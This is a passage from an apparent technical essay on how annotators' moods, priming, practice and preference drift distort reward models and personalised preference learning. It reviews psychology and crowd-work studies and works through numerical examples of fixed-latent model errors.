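The control's scores did not vary significantly with the time between surveys, the time of day, the idea's position in the survey, the quality of the ideas before it or whether the participant was a faculty member. With only two ratings of one idea from each person, the study could easily have missed small effects. Still, the lack of a clear effect of time does not support steady drift.

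The only significant predictor of the overall rating, and a strong one, was a weighted sum of the participant's own ratings of the control on the eight qualities. Before rating any ideas, participants had said how important each quality was to them, and the researchers used these answers as the weights. Zhang and colleagues reasonably take this result as a sign that people's stated criteria match their judgements, but it doesn't explain why the ratings changed. Someone who sees an idea as clearer and more original on the second occasion will rate it higher both on those qualities and overall, even if they value clarity and originality exactly as before.

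The study also tested the weights directly by estimating how strongly each quality predicted the overall score in each survey. None of the eight weights changed significantly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that scientists' priorities were stable but their leniency changed. A general increase in leniency would not affect a reward model trained on comparisons.

But these are the weights of the whole group. If half of the scientists came to care more about originality and the other half less, the group's weight would stay the same. The data can't reveal such changes in individuals, since seven ideas per survey are too few to estimate one person's weights on eight qualities.

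A separate group of 24 researchers, who rated all seven ideas again, provides better evidence. Their scores rose by 0.13 points on average, with a confidence interval from −0.24 to 0.51. Zhang and colleagues included this group to check whether familiarity with the survey raises scores. They found little sign that it does, and the result also gives little reason to expect scores to rise in general. Seven ideas form 21 pairs, so the 24 people provide 504 implied comparisons in each survey. Counting how many of these reversed would bring the study closer to the reward-model setting. In the main group, an average of 2.8 of the six AI-generated ideas also appeared in both surveys, adding around 175 repeats.

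Zhang and colleagues also calibrated an AI evaluator on the first set of ratings, from 41 faculty members, and used it to choose the AI-generated ideas for the second survey. These ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set. After subtracting each person's change on the control idea, the researchers found a loss of 0.16 points and concluded that the gain had disappeared. However, the confidence interval runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so a true gain of 0.29 is well within it. Subtracting a single noisy rating for each person also adds a lot of noise. The experiment supports including repeated items when measuring improvement, but it doesn't show that the improvement was temporary.

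### From patients and research ideas to chatbot answers

Kidney choices are useful for this question because the researchers know every feature of each option. An annotator comparing two chatbot answers isn't given a list of features and has to notice what differs. Ines might notice the length of the answers on Monday and a factual error on Thursday. Her choices could then vary more between sessions than those of someone reading eight labelled values, and kidney data would understate the changes.

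Other differences could make annotators' weights more stable than those of the kidney study's participants. Few people have ever had to allocate a kidney, so the participants may have formed their views during the study. Most annotators already have some idea of how long they like an answer to be, so they may have less to work out. Kidney choices also involve serious moral trade-offs, which could encourage people to reconsider their principles between sessions. Keswani and colleagues note that medical professionals might decide differently from their lay participants, and that larger changes might appear over periods longer than a few days.

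For single answers, the two settings look similar. The 68% agreement after three days in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is about what we would expect for the least stable kidney pairs. This supports using kidney data to estimate how noisy labels are, but it doesn't show whether weights change at the same rate.

Research ideas are closer to chatbot answers in form, since both are text that people judge on several qualities at once. But the raters in that study were experts scoring ideas in their own field. They may have read relevant papers between the surveys, which would give them good reason to change their minds about an idea without changing what they value.

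More direct evidence could come from asking people about AI itself. *PRISM-X* (2026) recontacted people who had taken part in the earlier PRISM study of chatbot feedback and showed them their own description of how an AI should behave. The 530 respondents rated whether it still represented their preferences, and could edit it until it did. This method avoids the noise of single choices and lets people explain what has changed. It may exaggerate stability, though, because approving an old answer takes less effort than rewriting it, and people may want to appear consistent. People's labels can also change while their description stays the same, since someone can still want "clear and honest" answers but change their mind about what counts as clear.

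*HorizonBench* (2026), a test of how well AI assistants keep up with changing preferences, includes a 13-week study in which 160 participants completed seven surveys about two weeks apart and gave 83,024 ratings. Participants also reported whether their planned events took place. For each event that did, the researchers compared six related preferences before it and two weeks later. They counted the event as changing the person's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

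This design covers a period in which drift is more plausible, and it links changes to possible causes. The three-point threshold excludes small fluctuations, but some noise will still exceed it. If random variation alone moved one rating in ten by that much, about 11% of events would appear to change someone's preferences. Planned events that never happened could provide a baseline if participants still re-rated the related preferences.

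## Do mood, recent examples and practice change what an annotator prefers?

Mood, the last few items an annotator saw and the act of labelling could each change their labels within hours or minutes. An annotator in a bad mood may care about different things, or may have the same preferences but read less carefully.

The Bradley–Terry formula can represent both if we add a number κ for how carefully the annotator answers in session s:

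$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(\kappa_s\,[\,r(A, z_s) - r(B, z_s)\,]\big)$$

If κ falls from 1 to 0.75 and z stays the same, Ines picks the short answer about Paris 74% of the time instead of 80%. Most reward models have no κ, so they would fit a reward difference of 1.05 instead of 1.4. In the design where her weights add up to one, her estimated weight on brevity would drop from 0.85 to 0.76.

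### Mood and the quality of crowd work

Research on mood among online workers has mostly measured performance. In *Just the Right Mood for HIT!*, Qiu, Gadiraju and Bozzon (2020) recruited 600 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker first picked which of nine drawings best matched their mood, then did one of four tasks: finding a shop's star rating on Google Maps, judging the sentiment of a review, reading distorted letters or naming the animal in a picture. They used either an ordinary web page or one of two chatbots, one brisk and enthusiastic, the other slower and more polite. Each of the 12 combinations of task and interface had 50 workers.

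About 74% of the workers reported a pleasant mood and 23% an unpleasant one. Qiu and colleagues left out the few who felt neutral. They report that workers in a pleasant mood produced results of over 20% higher quality, but that figure is the best case, from the shop-rating task. In that task, workers in a pleasant mood got 68.2% of answers right with the brisk chatbot, compared with 46.3% for those in an unpleasant mood. With the polite chatbot, the figures were 63.3% and 43.1%.

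Even these gaps are uncertain, because each comparison includes only about 11 workers in an unpleasant mood, and the p-values of 0.031 and 0.033 would not be significant after correction for the number of tasks and interfaces. A bad mood also did not always mean poor work or less effort. On the web page, workers in an unpleasant mood got 76.1% of the shop ratings right. When the polite chatbot asked for judgements of reviews, workers in an unpleasant mood completed 10.8 optional items on average, compared with 7.2 for those in a pleasant mood.

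The researchers could mark answers to all four tasks as right or wrong, so the study can link mood to mistakes, which concerns κ, but can't show whether mood changes which of two acceptable answers someone prefers. Earlier crowd-work research reviewed by Qiu and colleagues linked mood to engagement and performance, and it has the same limit. Qiu and colleagues also recorded moods rather than inducing them, so the unhappy workers may have differed in other ways, such as how tired they were.

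### Passing feelings and moral judgements

To learn whether a feeling changes people's evaluations, researchers have to induce it and then ask questions that have no correct answer. Psychologists have done this many times with disgust and moral judgement. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, explain that disgust is convenient to study because people can feel it when nobody has done anything wrong, whereas anger usually involves a judgement that someone has.

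Disgust is "incidental" when its source, such as a bad smell in the room, is unrelated to the act the person is judging. A reward model should learn Ines's disgust at an answer, because that reaction is part of her opinion of the answer, but it shouldn't learn disgust caused by something else, such as her lunch.

Landy and Goodwin combined 50 published and unpublished studies that induced disgust, unrelated to what was being judged, before or during a moral judgement task. Disgust made judgements slightly harsher, with a d of 0.11, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within groups. At that size, a randomly chosen disgusted person would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen other person about 53% of the time. When they corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, d was −0.01. They also regard 0.11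 as an upper bound, because many of the studies had flaws that could inflate it.

The effect seemed strongest when researchers used tastes or smells. In the best-known taste experiment (Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz, 2011), which had 57 participants, those who drank something bitter judged moral offences far more harshly than those who drank water (d = 1.09). With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen bitter drinker would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen water drinker about 78% of the time.

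Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, combined 11 repetitions of the experiment, with 1,137 participants in total. People drank a bitter herbal mixture, water or a sweet drink, then rated how wrong six acts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The acts included shoplifting and a man cooking and eating his dead dog.

| Drink | How disgusting it was (1 to 7) | Mean wrongness, all participants | Mean wrongness, participants with no suspicion of the hypothesis |
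|---|---|---|---|
| Bitter | 5.84 | 70.65 | 72.42 |
| Water | 1.36 | 68.94 | 67.90 |
| Sweet | 1.95 | 71.29 | 72.15 |

The bitter drink clearly disgusted people, so a weak drink doesn't explain the failure to find a large effect. In one type of analysis, bitter drinkers were significantly harsher than water drinkers, and the difference was larger among people who hadn't guessed the purpose of the experiment. But the sweet drink had about the same effect as the bitter one, which is hard to explain by disgust. Across the whole sample, the averages were close enough for Ghelfi and colleagues to rule out an effect larger than 0.30 standard deviations in either direction.

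*The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* also reports no direct effect of disgust in two samples totalling 1,412 people, and no sign that any effect depended on how sensitive people were to their own bodily states. *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* describes the evidence as mixed and says it is unclear whether the effects of incidental disgust replicate. Most attempts to repeat older findings that a passing mood changes people's reported life satisfaction have also failed.

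Even if disgust did make people harsher about everything, that would barely affect a reward model trained on comparisons. Mood can change z only if it changes the relative importance an annotator gives to different qualities.

A few experiments report such changes. In Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, participants judged offences while holding one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or water at room temperature. In the first study, the ice-water group judged most severely, so discomfort seemed to matter more than disgust. In the second, imitation vomit led people to recommend harsher punishment for "purity" violations than for other offences, and ice water did the opposite. If that pattern carried over to chatbot answers, a disgusted annotator might mark down a crude answer more than a dishonest one, which could reverse their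 choice between the two.

*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes two studies in which American undergraduates made moral judgements while listening to happy or neutral music. The analysis separately estimated their sensitivity to consequences, their sensitivity to moral norms and their reluctance to act. Those who heard happy music were less sensitive to moral norms. Sensitivity to norms works like a weight in z, so this is closer to a change in preference than a general increase in severity. Given the failed replications with disgust, though, two studies with students don't settle whether moods change weights in general.

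### Mood while comparing AI responses

No published study appears to have recorded or induced mood while people compared AI responses. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that strain makes annotators favour answers that offer validation, but says that testing this idea requires direct evidence from raters.

A project could easily collect that evidence by asking annotators for their mood at the start of every session and repeating some pairs in which one answer is warm and the other is blunt but equally accurate. If reversals on low-mood days mostly favoured the warm answers, that would suggest that a low mood makes Ines want reassurance, and doesn't just make her careless. Researchers should compare each annotator's good and bad days, since people who are usually cheerful may have different tastes from people who usually aren't.

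Recording moods can't prove that mood causes the reversals, because a bad mood may come with poor sleep or a late shift, which could cause them instead. Inducing moods would be a better test, but Qiu and colleagues consider it unethical to put workers in an unpleasant mood for research. An experiment could still play cheerful music before a random half of the sessions and neutral music before the rest.

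### A conversation that shifts priorities

There is better evidence that a conversation with a language model can briefly change what people say is important to them. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, gave 200 US adults three dilemmas, one at a time, about conflicts between personal interests and obligations to others. In one, the choice was whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay where a partner was happy. After writing advice on a dilemma, participants read 19 short descriptions of people and rated how similar each person was to them, from 1 to 6.

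Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 of the participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, 50 with each. The models had instructions to help people think without recommending an action or promoting any values. The other 50 participants read a fixed summary written by AI. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

Rahman and colleagues scored each person's priorities as their average rating of personal values, such as achievement and independence, minus their average rating of social values, such as tradition and concern for others. Someone who rates everything high gets the same score as someone who rates everything low. Like z, the score therefore represents how much a person cares about some qualities relative to others.

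From the first dilemma to the second, the score rose more in the conversation groups than in the control group, by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). After the third dilemma, which took about six minutes, the differences from the control group were between −0.06 and 0.08 points, and none was significant.

The shift faded slightly less than it appears from these numbers, because the conversation groups moved only part of the way back to their starting points. Between the second and third dilemmas, their scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points, while the control group's score rose by 0.11. About a third of the disappearance of the gap between the groups therefore came from the control group's rise.

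The cause of the shift is also unclear. The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than reading the summary, and the models could raise new considerations, whereas the summary only restated points from the dilemma. All three comparisons share one control group, so if those 50 people scored unusually low after the second dilemma, all three effects would look too large. Rahman and colleagues did not score which action people recommended, so we don't know whether the shift changed anyone's decision.

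Still, the experiment is relevant to annotators who chat with a model before rating its answers, as people did for the PRISM dataset. Suppose a population consists of people like Ines and Tomas, whose reward differences are 1.4 and −1.4, and a conversation moves Ines's preference about length half a standard deviation toward Tomas's. Her reward difference would fall to 0.7, and her probability of choosing the short answer would fall from 0.80 to 0.67. Her choice just after the conversation would match her choice on an ordinary day 60% of the time, compared with 68% for two choices made on ordinary days.

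Participants' ratings of the assistants' quality, likeability and trustworthiness did not significantly predict how far their priorities moved, so asking annotators what they think of the model probably wouldn't show whose priorities had moved.

### Labels pulled towards earlier ones

Annotators see items one after another, and each item may influence the next label. An emotional item can make people judge the following one as closer to it in emotion, which psychologists call affective priming. People who expect a random sequence to alternate may instead avoid giving the same answer several times in a row. Earlier research has reported this pattern among asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires.

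In *Unintentional affective priming during labeling may bias labels*, Shen, Lapedriza and Picard (2019) tested which pattern is stronger when people label faces. They generated expressions with software, ranging from angry or sad to happy, and asked online workers to rate each one on a seven-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive.

In one experiment, researchers counted how many positive or negative faces came just before each neutral face. Over ten random orderings, the correlation between this count and the neutral face's rating ranged from −0.19 to 0.33. The four significant correlations were all positive. However, some neutral faces looked happier than others, and if these happened to follow happy faces, the correlation would be positive even without priming.

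A further experiment removed this problem by showing the same neutral face to some people after two to four positive faces and to others after the same number of negative ones. Depending on the length of the run, 50% to 58% of the faces were rated higher on average after positive faces, and 31% to 43% were rated lower. These percentages are consistent with 42, 30 and 24 faces for the three lengths, which would mean 53 faces were rated higher and 35 lower in total. If each face were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time. No single face showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests, but each had only about ten ratings in each condition. The experiment therefore suggests, but does not establish, that ratings shift slightly towards the earlier faces.

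*Affective Priming in Emotional Annotations and its Effect on Speech Emotion Recognition* (Martinez-Lucas, Salman and colleagues, 2025) analysed a far larger dataset of 890,851 labels of short English speech clips from 71,696 sessions. A session ended once the annotator had been idle for 15 minutes. Annotators heard the clips in random order and rated each one from 1 to 7 on three scales, including one from negative to positive.

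The researchers picked out cases where an annotator had given at least three scores in the previous two minutes and those scores were all low (1 or 2), all middling (3 to 5) or all high (6 or 7). They compared the annotator's next score with the average that other people gave the same clip. The next score was above that average after a run of high scores and below it after a run of low scores. Middling runs made little difference. The same pattern appeared in a smaller collection of Mandarin speech.

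A serious weakness of this analysis is that it doesn't separate priming from a lasting habit of scoring high. An annotator who gives nearly everything a 6 or 7 will often have a run of high scores, and their next score will also be above other people's, even if earlier clips have no influence. Their scores would also be furthest from the average on clips that others rated low. This habit could also explain why Martinez-Lucas and colleagues found larger differences when a clip was unlike the run before it, which they attribute to priming.

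Because the order was random, researchers could run a better test on the data by classifying the earlier clips by other people's ratings instead of the annotator's own. An annotator's habits can't influence which clips they heard, so any remaining link would be good evidence of priming. Shen and colleagues made a similar comparison with faces. They found positive correlations between each rating and the same person's previous rating, but no significant correlation with the expression that the software had given the previous face.

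Better predictions don't show that the training labels are free of priming. Martinez-Lucas and colleagues grouped clips by estimated priming and trained emotion-recognition models on each group. The models trained on the clips with the most estimated priming performed best, mainly because they did better on extreme emotions.

### How recent items could imitate a session state

Emotion ratings are judgements about a face or a voice, so the influence of earlier items on them doesn't mean that the annotator's preferences have changed. Earlier items may also affect comparisons less than ratings, because Ines can judge each answer against the other and has less need to rely on earlier items.

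Recent items could still affect a comparison if they draw attention to one quality. After several answers full of padding, Ines may be quicker to notice padding in the next one. We can represent this by adding a short-lived term v to the reward difference for the nth pair in a session:

$$v_n = \lambda\, v_{n-1} + c\, x_{n-1}$$

Here x is +1 if the previous pair made padding stand out, −1 if it made a lack of detail stand out, and 0 if it did neither. The number c is the strength of the effect, and λ is the share of it that carries over to the next pair.

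If c and λ are both 0.5, a long run of padded answers raises v to 1. Ines's reward difference for the short answer becomes 2.4, and her probability of picking it rises from 0.80 to 0.92. After five pairs that draw attention to neither quality, v falls back to 0.03. Her usual value, m, does not change.

If the two kinds of pair are equally common and come in random order, v averages zero but has a standard deviation of 0.58. An annotator who sees the same pair twice will then give the same answer more often if the two showings are close together than if they are at opposite ends of the session. Unlike with drift, agreement stops falling once the showings are more than a few pairs apart, and it is no lower in the next session.

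Batches are a bigger problem. If Monday's pairs all come from a source with many padded answers, v stays near 1 for most of the session, and Ines's labels look as if she had a session state. Tomas's labels would shift in the same direction if he labelled the same batch. Engineers can avoid this by mixing sources within each session. They can also test whether the material caused the shift by comparing annotators who labelled the same repeated pairs after different batches. No such comparison exists yet for chatbot answers, so the values of c and λ here are only illustrative.

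The order of answers within a pair also affects ratings. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, showed people two chatbot answers one after the other, as text or speech, and asked them to rate each from 1 to 100. The second answer scored about 2.6 points higher on average. Randomising the order prevents this effect from favouring one kind of answer, but the effect then adds noise to individual labels.

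### Speed without a change in average ratings

Broukhim and colleagues also found that participants got faster with practice, while their average ratings barely changed. Each of the 94 participants rated answers from 20 PRISM conversations. The fitted trend implies that people reading text took about 43% less time on the last conversation than on the first, and people listening to speech about 26% less. Broukhim and colleagues conclude that participants became more efficient rather than less careful.

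A steady average is consistent with that conclusion, but also with changes in her preferences or attention. If Ines came to dislike long answers more, her ratings of long answers would fall and her ratings of short ones could rise, leaving the average unchanged. The average also wouldn't change if she stopped reading and moved the slider at random around her usual score. A more informative analysis would check whether the effect of length on ratings changed over the 20 conversations, and whether participants came to agree with one another less. Twenty conversations are also little practice compared with the thousands of pairs that some paid annotators label.

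### Preferences that form during labelling

Practice could shape an annotator's preferences as well as increase their labelling speed. If people build their preferences as they answer, as Slovic argues, an annotator's early labels may help to create the preference behind later ones. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) found that repeated choice helps to stabilise preferences.

Suppose Ines has never thought about whether a chatbot should give sources. When she first compares answers with and without them, she labels by whatever comes to mind. She eventually settles on a rule that factual answers need a source and casual ones don't. Her usual value m moves a lot in the first session and hardly at all in the fifth. This drift slows down over time, so her labels should agree more between the fourth and fifth sessions than between the first and second.

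Greater care would have the same effect on agreement. But if Ines has only become more careful, weights fitted to her first session should predict her fifth-session labels better than they predict held-back labels from the first. If she has settled on a new rule, those weights should predict her fifth-session labels less well on the pairs where the rule matters. Greater care, a new rule or tiredness could each explain why some participants in the kidney study relied on fewer features in later sessions.

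High agreement late in a project therefore doesn't prove that an annotator had the same preferences at the start. Early examples might influence which rule someone adopts. If Ines's first session includes an answer with an invented reference, she may come to distrust cited sources, while Tomas, who saw only genuine references, may come to expect answers to include them.

Shankar and colleagues (2024) found a related change in people grading language model outputs, who revised their criteria as they graded. People need criteria to grade answers, but they often discover those criteria by seeing answers that violate them.

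A revised criterion may not be a changed preference. Ines may always have disliked invented references but not thought to check for them until the twelfth pair. Her labels would then change even if her underlying values stayed the same. For a reward model, the practical result is similar to a changed preference, because z represents how an answer's qualities affect her choices, and a quality she doesn't check can't affect them.

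Researchers can check whether an annotator's criteria have changed by showing the first dozen pairs again at the end of the session. If Ines has adopted a rule about sources, most of her reversals should be on pairs where one answer has an invented reference, and nearly all of them should go against that answer. Repeating the pairs a week later would show whether she kept the rule. Annotators could also write down their criteria before the first pair and after the last, which would help distinguish a new rule from a passing reaction to recent answers.

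## What goes wrong in a fixed-latent model if the variable moves?

A fixed-latent model attributes all the inconsistency in a person's labels to choice noise. If the person also has session states, the model's estimate of their usual value includes part of the state, and its reported uncertainty is too small. Both errors are easiest to see with normal distributions, where the arithmetic is simple.

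### Twenty labels from one session

Let z be a single number, such as the strength of an annotator's taste for brevity. Annotators' usual values, m, have mean 0 and variance 1, and each session adds a state u with mean 0 and variance 0.5. To keep the algebra short, we can treat each label as a noisy reading of z instead of a choice between two answers:

$$x = m + u + e$$

where e is noise with variance 4. The noise is large because one comparison reveals little about a person.

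A fixed-latent model leaves out u. After n labels with average x̄, its estimate and reported variance are

$$\hat z = w\,\bar x, \qquad \text{reported variance} = \frac{1}{1+n/4} = 1-w, \qquad w = \frac{n}{n+4}$$

With 20 labels, w is 5/6 and the reported variance is 0.17. But if all 20 labels come from one session, they share the same u, and averaging them doesn't reduce it. Their average is m + u plus noise with variance 4/20, or 0.2. The mean squared error about the annotator's usual value is therefore

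$$(1-w)^2 + w^2\,(0.5 + 0.2) = 0.51$$

This is three times the variance the model reports. The expression simplifies to (1 − w) + 0.5w², which is the reported variance plus the session state's contribution. More labels from the same session reduce the first term and increase the second, so the error levels off at 0.5 while the reported variance falls towards zero.

A model that includes u would treat the session's average as a single reading of m with variance 0.7, so the variance of its estimate is 1/(1 + 1/0.7), or 0.41. More labels from that session can't reduce it below 1/(1 + 1/0.5), or 0.33. If the 20 labels instead include five from each of four sessions, each session's average has variance 0.5 + 4/5, or 1.3, and the variance of the estimate falls to 1/(1 + 4/1.3), or 0.25.

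| Labels | Sessions | Variance a fixed-latent model reports | Its actual mean squared error | Variance when the model includes session states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The fixed-latent model's 95% interval contains the person's usual value only 74% of the time after 20 labels from one session, and only 41% after 100.

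### A passing state stored as a lasting preference

Suppose Ines's usual value is 1, so she likes brevity more than most people do. On Thursday her state is −1, so her labels that day average close to 0. From 20 of these labels, a fixed-latent model would estimate that her taste for brevity is about average, with a reported standard deviation of 0.41, which puts her usual value almost two and a half standard deviations from the estimate. An assistant that stores this estimate will keep giving her longer answers than she wants after Thursday's state has passed. Poddar and colleagues list as a key assumption that the labels used to infer z accurately represent the user.

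Later sessions correct the estimate, but slowly if the first session was long. A fixed-latent model weights each session by its number of labels, so a session of 100 labels counts ten times as much as a session of 10. With the variances in this example, it should count only about 1.7 times as much, because each session contains only one draw of the state.

Drift causes a more persistent error, and the more an assistant has learned about the old preference, the longer it takes to learn the new one. Suppose Ines gives 100 labels while her value is 1, and then it changes permanently to −1. Twenty labels later, a typical estimate is still about 0.65, with a reported standard deviation of 0.18, so her current value is nine standard deviations away. The estimate won't reach zero until she has given another 80 labels.

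Real changes may be much smaller than this. In the kidney study, prediction errors for the least stable participants rose by only a few percentage points over later sessions.

### Questions that stop too early

Some systems choose which pairs to show a new user to estimate z from fewer labels. Poddar and colleagues select the set of pairs whose labels should provide the most information about z, as measured by the encoder's distribution. In their simulations, this matched ordinary questioning with half as many questions.

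An engineer might stop collecting labels once the reported variance falls below some threshold, say 0.20. In the Gaussian example, a fixed-latent model reaches 0.20 after 16 labels. If all of them come from one session, the actual mean squared error is 0.52, and no number of further labels from that session would bring it down to 0.20. That would take three sessions of 16 labels, four sessions of 8, or 18 sessions of one.

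Asking questions on another day reduces the error much more than asking better questions. Making each question twice as informative, which halves the noise variance from 4 to 2, would reduce the error after 20 labels from one session only from 0.51 to 0.50. In a model that includes session states, after 20 labels from one session, a label from a new session reduces the variance about ten times as much as another label from the same session. A fixed-latent model assigns the two labels equal value, so it gives no reason to wait for a new session.

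### One person encoded as two people

The encoder in Variational Preference Learning receives labels without the annotator's identity. When Poddar and colleagues plotted its estimates for two simulated types of annotator, the label sets formed clusters that matched the types. With real annotators, two clusters could also come from the same people in two different states. If Ines labels one batch when she wants brief answers and another when she wants detail, the encoder may place the batches in different clusters.

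In the Gaussian example, an engineer could compare estimates from two batches of 20 labels to test whether they came from the same person. If z were constant, an engineer testing at the 5% level would wrongly attribute one person's batches to different people 5% of the time. With session states, this error rate would be 29% for batches from separate sessions.

A fixed-latent model also gets the population variance wrong if each annotator labels in only one session. The values it recovers have a variance of 1.5, of which 0.5 comes from session states, so researchers would overstate the variance between people's usual preferences by half. They could also mistake differences in mood or time of day for different types of annotator.

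Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* that variation within people can be larger than variation between them. They took three posts by each of 1,667 Reddit users, each post from a different community, and used GPT-4o to infer the writer's personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk. Variation within people made up 72% to 74% of the total variance in the scores, although this figure combines psychological states with measurement error.

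Harry and colleagues argue that error can't account for most of the variation within people, partly because two methods of extracting features from the posts gave similar percentages. But the two methods barely agreed on the scores themselves, with an average correlation of 0.06 for the same characteristic. Harry and colleagues attribute this to differences in calibration, but a higher or wider scale would not lower a correlation. Much of the variation within people is therefore probably specific to the method, and the study doesn't show that states account for nearly three-quarters of anyone's preferences. Its design does illustrate the risk of a fixed-latent model, since a system that saw only one post per person would have counted all of this variation as differences between people.

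### Test scores from the same session

Researchers usually test a personalised model by inferring z from some of a person's labels and predicting others. If both sets come from one session, they share the session state, so the test also rewards the model for predicting the effects of that state, which won't last.

In the Gaussian example, the estimate from 20 labels correctly places a person above or below average in their taste for brevity 89% of the time for the session that supplied the labels and 72% of the time for a different session. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so a test within the session would show a 39-point gain from personalisation, while a returning user would get a 22-point gain. The gap between sessions would be smaller for predictions of individual choices, because choice noise limits accuracy in both cases.

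Splitting the labels by time doesn't necessarily prevent this. In their benchmark, Ryan and colleagues put each user's conversations in order and used the first 50% to infer preferences, the next 20% for validation and the last 30% for testing, so no conversation appears on both sides of the split. But the median PRISM user in the benchmark had only five conversations, and Kirk and colleagues report that PRISM conversations lasted 9.3 minutes on average. For most people, the labels used for inference and testing probably came less than an hour apart.

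Variational Preference Learning predicted about 58% of the PRISM choices in this benchmark, so a shared session state could not have added much to its score. But the benchmark kept only pairs on which AI judges disagreed, and a shared state might inflate the score more on easier data. Researchers could check this by testing on conversations from a later sitting, which would remove much of the shared state. PRISM already allows this test, because it records when each conversation ended and some participants spread the task over several sittings.

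Studies in other fields show how much the choice of train-test split can matter. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) examines models that predict how long a line of software will survive before a programmer removes it. Concordance, the probability that the model correctly ranks two lines (0.5 is chance), was 0.83 when the researchers split the lines by file, about 0.75 when they split them by the edit that added them, and 0.72 when they tested the model on a later period. Lines from the same edit share circumstances, much as labels from the same session do.

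Keeping each person's data on one side of the split is not always enough either. *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (2026) examines models that predict whether people feel too hot or too cold. Earlier researchers had trained and tested on different people, but those people worked in the same building or lived in the same city over the same period, so a model could do well by learning about the weather. The replication recommends training on an earlier period and testing on a later one, with a gap between them, though its own experiments did not do this. A similar problem could arise when annotators label the same batch in the same week.

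*PRISM-X* is the clearest test with a long gap between labelling and evaluation. The researchers trained two chatbots on labels people gave in late 2023. One had a set of learned numbers for each person, and the other pooled everyone's labels. In September 2025, 530 of those people talked to both chatbots and two other models without knowing which was which. They rated the personalised chatbot 1.46 points higher than the pooled one on a scale from 0 to 100. When they ranked the models after a full conversation, the difference between these two chatbots was not statistically significant.

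The advantage could be small because much of each person's learned variable was a temporary state, but there are other possible causes. The researchers suggest that the pooled chatbot may already have learned what people want on particular topics, and that participants may have returned to the same topics. There may also have been too few labels per person to learn much. A comparison on labels from the original session would help. If the advantage was large in 2023 and small in 2025, that would point to a change in preferences or a temporary state.

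### Smaller reward differences after averaging

Labels from many sessions prevent the model from storing one day's state, but they introduce a subtler error. Take Ines's usual reward difference of 1.4 for the pair about Paris, with session shifts of +1 or −1 as before. Over many sessions she picks the short answer 75.8% of the time. A fixed-latent model fits the single reward difference that gives this frequency:

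$$\ln\frac{0.758}{0.242} \approx 1.14$$

The fitted difference is smaller than her usual 1.4 because the logistic curve flattens at high probabilities. A shift towards the short answer raises her probability of choosing it by less than an equal shift away from it lowers that probability. With shifts of ±2, the fitted difference would be only 0.67. Extra sessions don't correct this, since they only make the estimate of 75.8% more precise.

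The right probability for predicting Ines's label in a random future session is 75.8%. The error matters when the model compares pairs that session states affect differently. Suppose a third answer about Paris is clumsy but as short as the good one, so her reward for it is lower by the same amount, 1.2, in every session. If she compares the long answer and the clumsy answer only with the good one, the model will place the long answer 1.14 below the good one and the clumsy answer 1.2 below. It will therefore rank the long answer above the clumsy one, although she usually prefers the clumsy one by 0.2. Comparing the long answer directly with the clumsy one would push the model towards the right order.

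Carelessness also shrinks reward differences, but it shrinks all of them together and so doesn't change their order.

### States that many annotators share

This section has so far treated each annotator's state as independent of the others'. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, by Elena Kopteva and Vitaliy Hlynianyi-Zhuk, considers what would happen if working conditions pushed many annotators in the same direction. Under their rater-state hypothesis, strained annotators favour validating answers, and a reward model trained on their labels learns to favour them too.

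Suppose a share f of the labels comes from annotators in a shifted state, and the shift changes the probability of choosing the validating answer by δ. If p₀ is the probability without any shift, the average probability in the data is

$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

If 20% of labels come from shifted annotators and the shift is 15 percentage points, fδ is 0.03. For two answers that annotators would otherwise choose equally often, the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.53. The change in the fitted reward difference is

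$$\Delta r = \ln\frac{0.53}{0.47} - \ln\frac{0.50}{0.50} \approx 0.12$$

The next stage trains the chatbot to earn high rewards, with a penalty for departing from a reference policy, usually the chatbot as it was before this training. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\lambda\big)$$

where π(y) is the probability of giving response y. A change of 0.12 in the reward difference therefore multiplies the odds of the validating answer, relative to the other one, by exp(0.12/λ).

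| Penalty λ | Factor by which the odds change |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.27 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.05 | 11 |

A small λ makes the factor large, but it also amplifies genuine preferences. At λ = 0.1, a genuine reward difference of 1.4 changes the odds by a factor of more than a million, which a bias of 0.12 could not overcome. The bias would matter most between otherwise almost equally good answers, where a slight but consistent advantage for validation could affect many responses.

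All the numbers in this calculation are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that nobody has measured these values in real RLHF data, and that the formula describes an ideal optimum which actual training may not reach. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators and people who label harmful material. They suggest that strain could also affect preference labels, because some workers may move between moderation and preference tasks, and because preference tasks can themselves include prompts about abuse or suicide. Public reports don't establish how often either happens.

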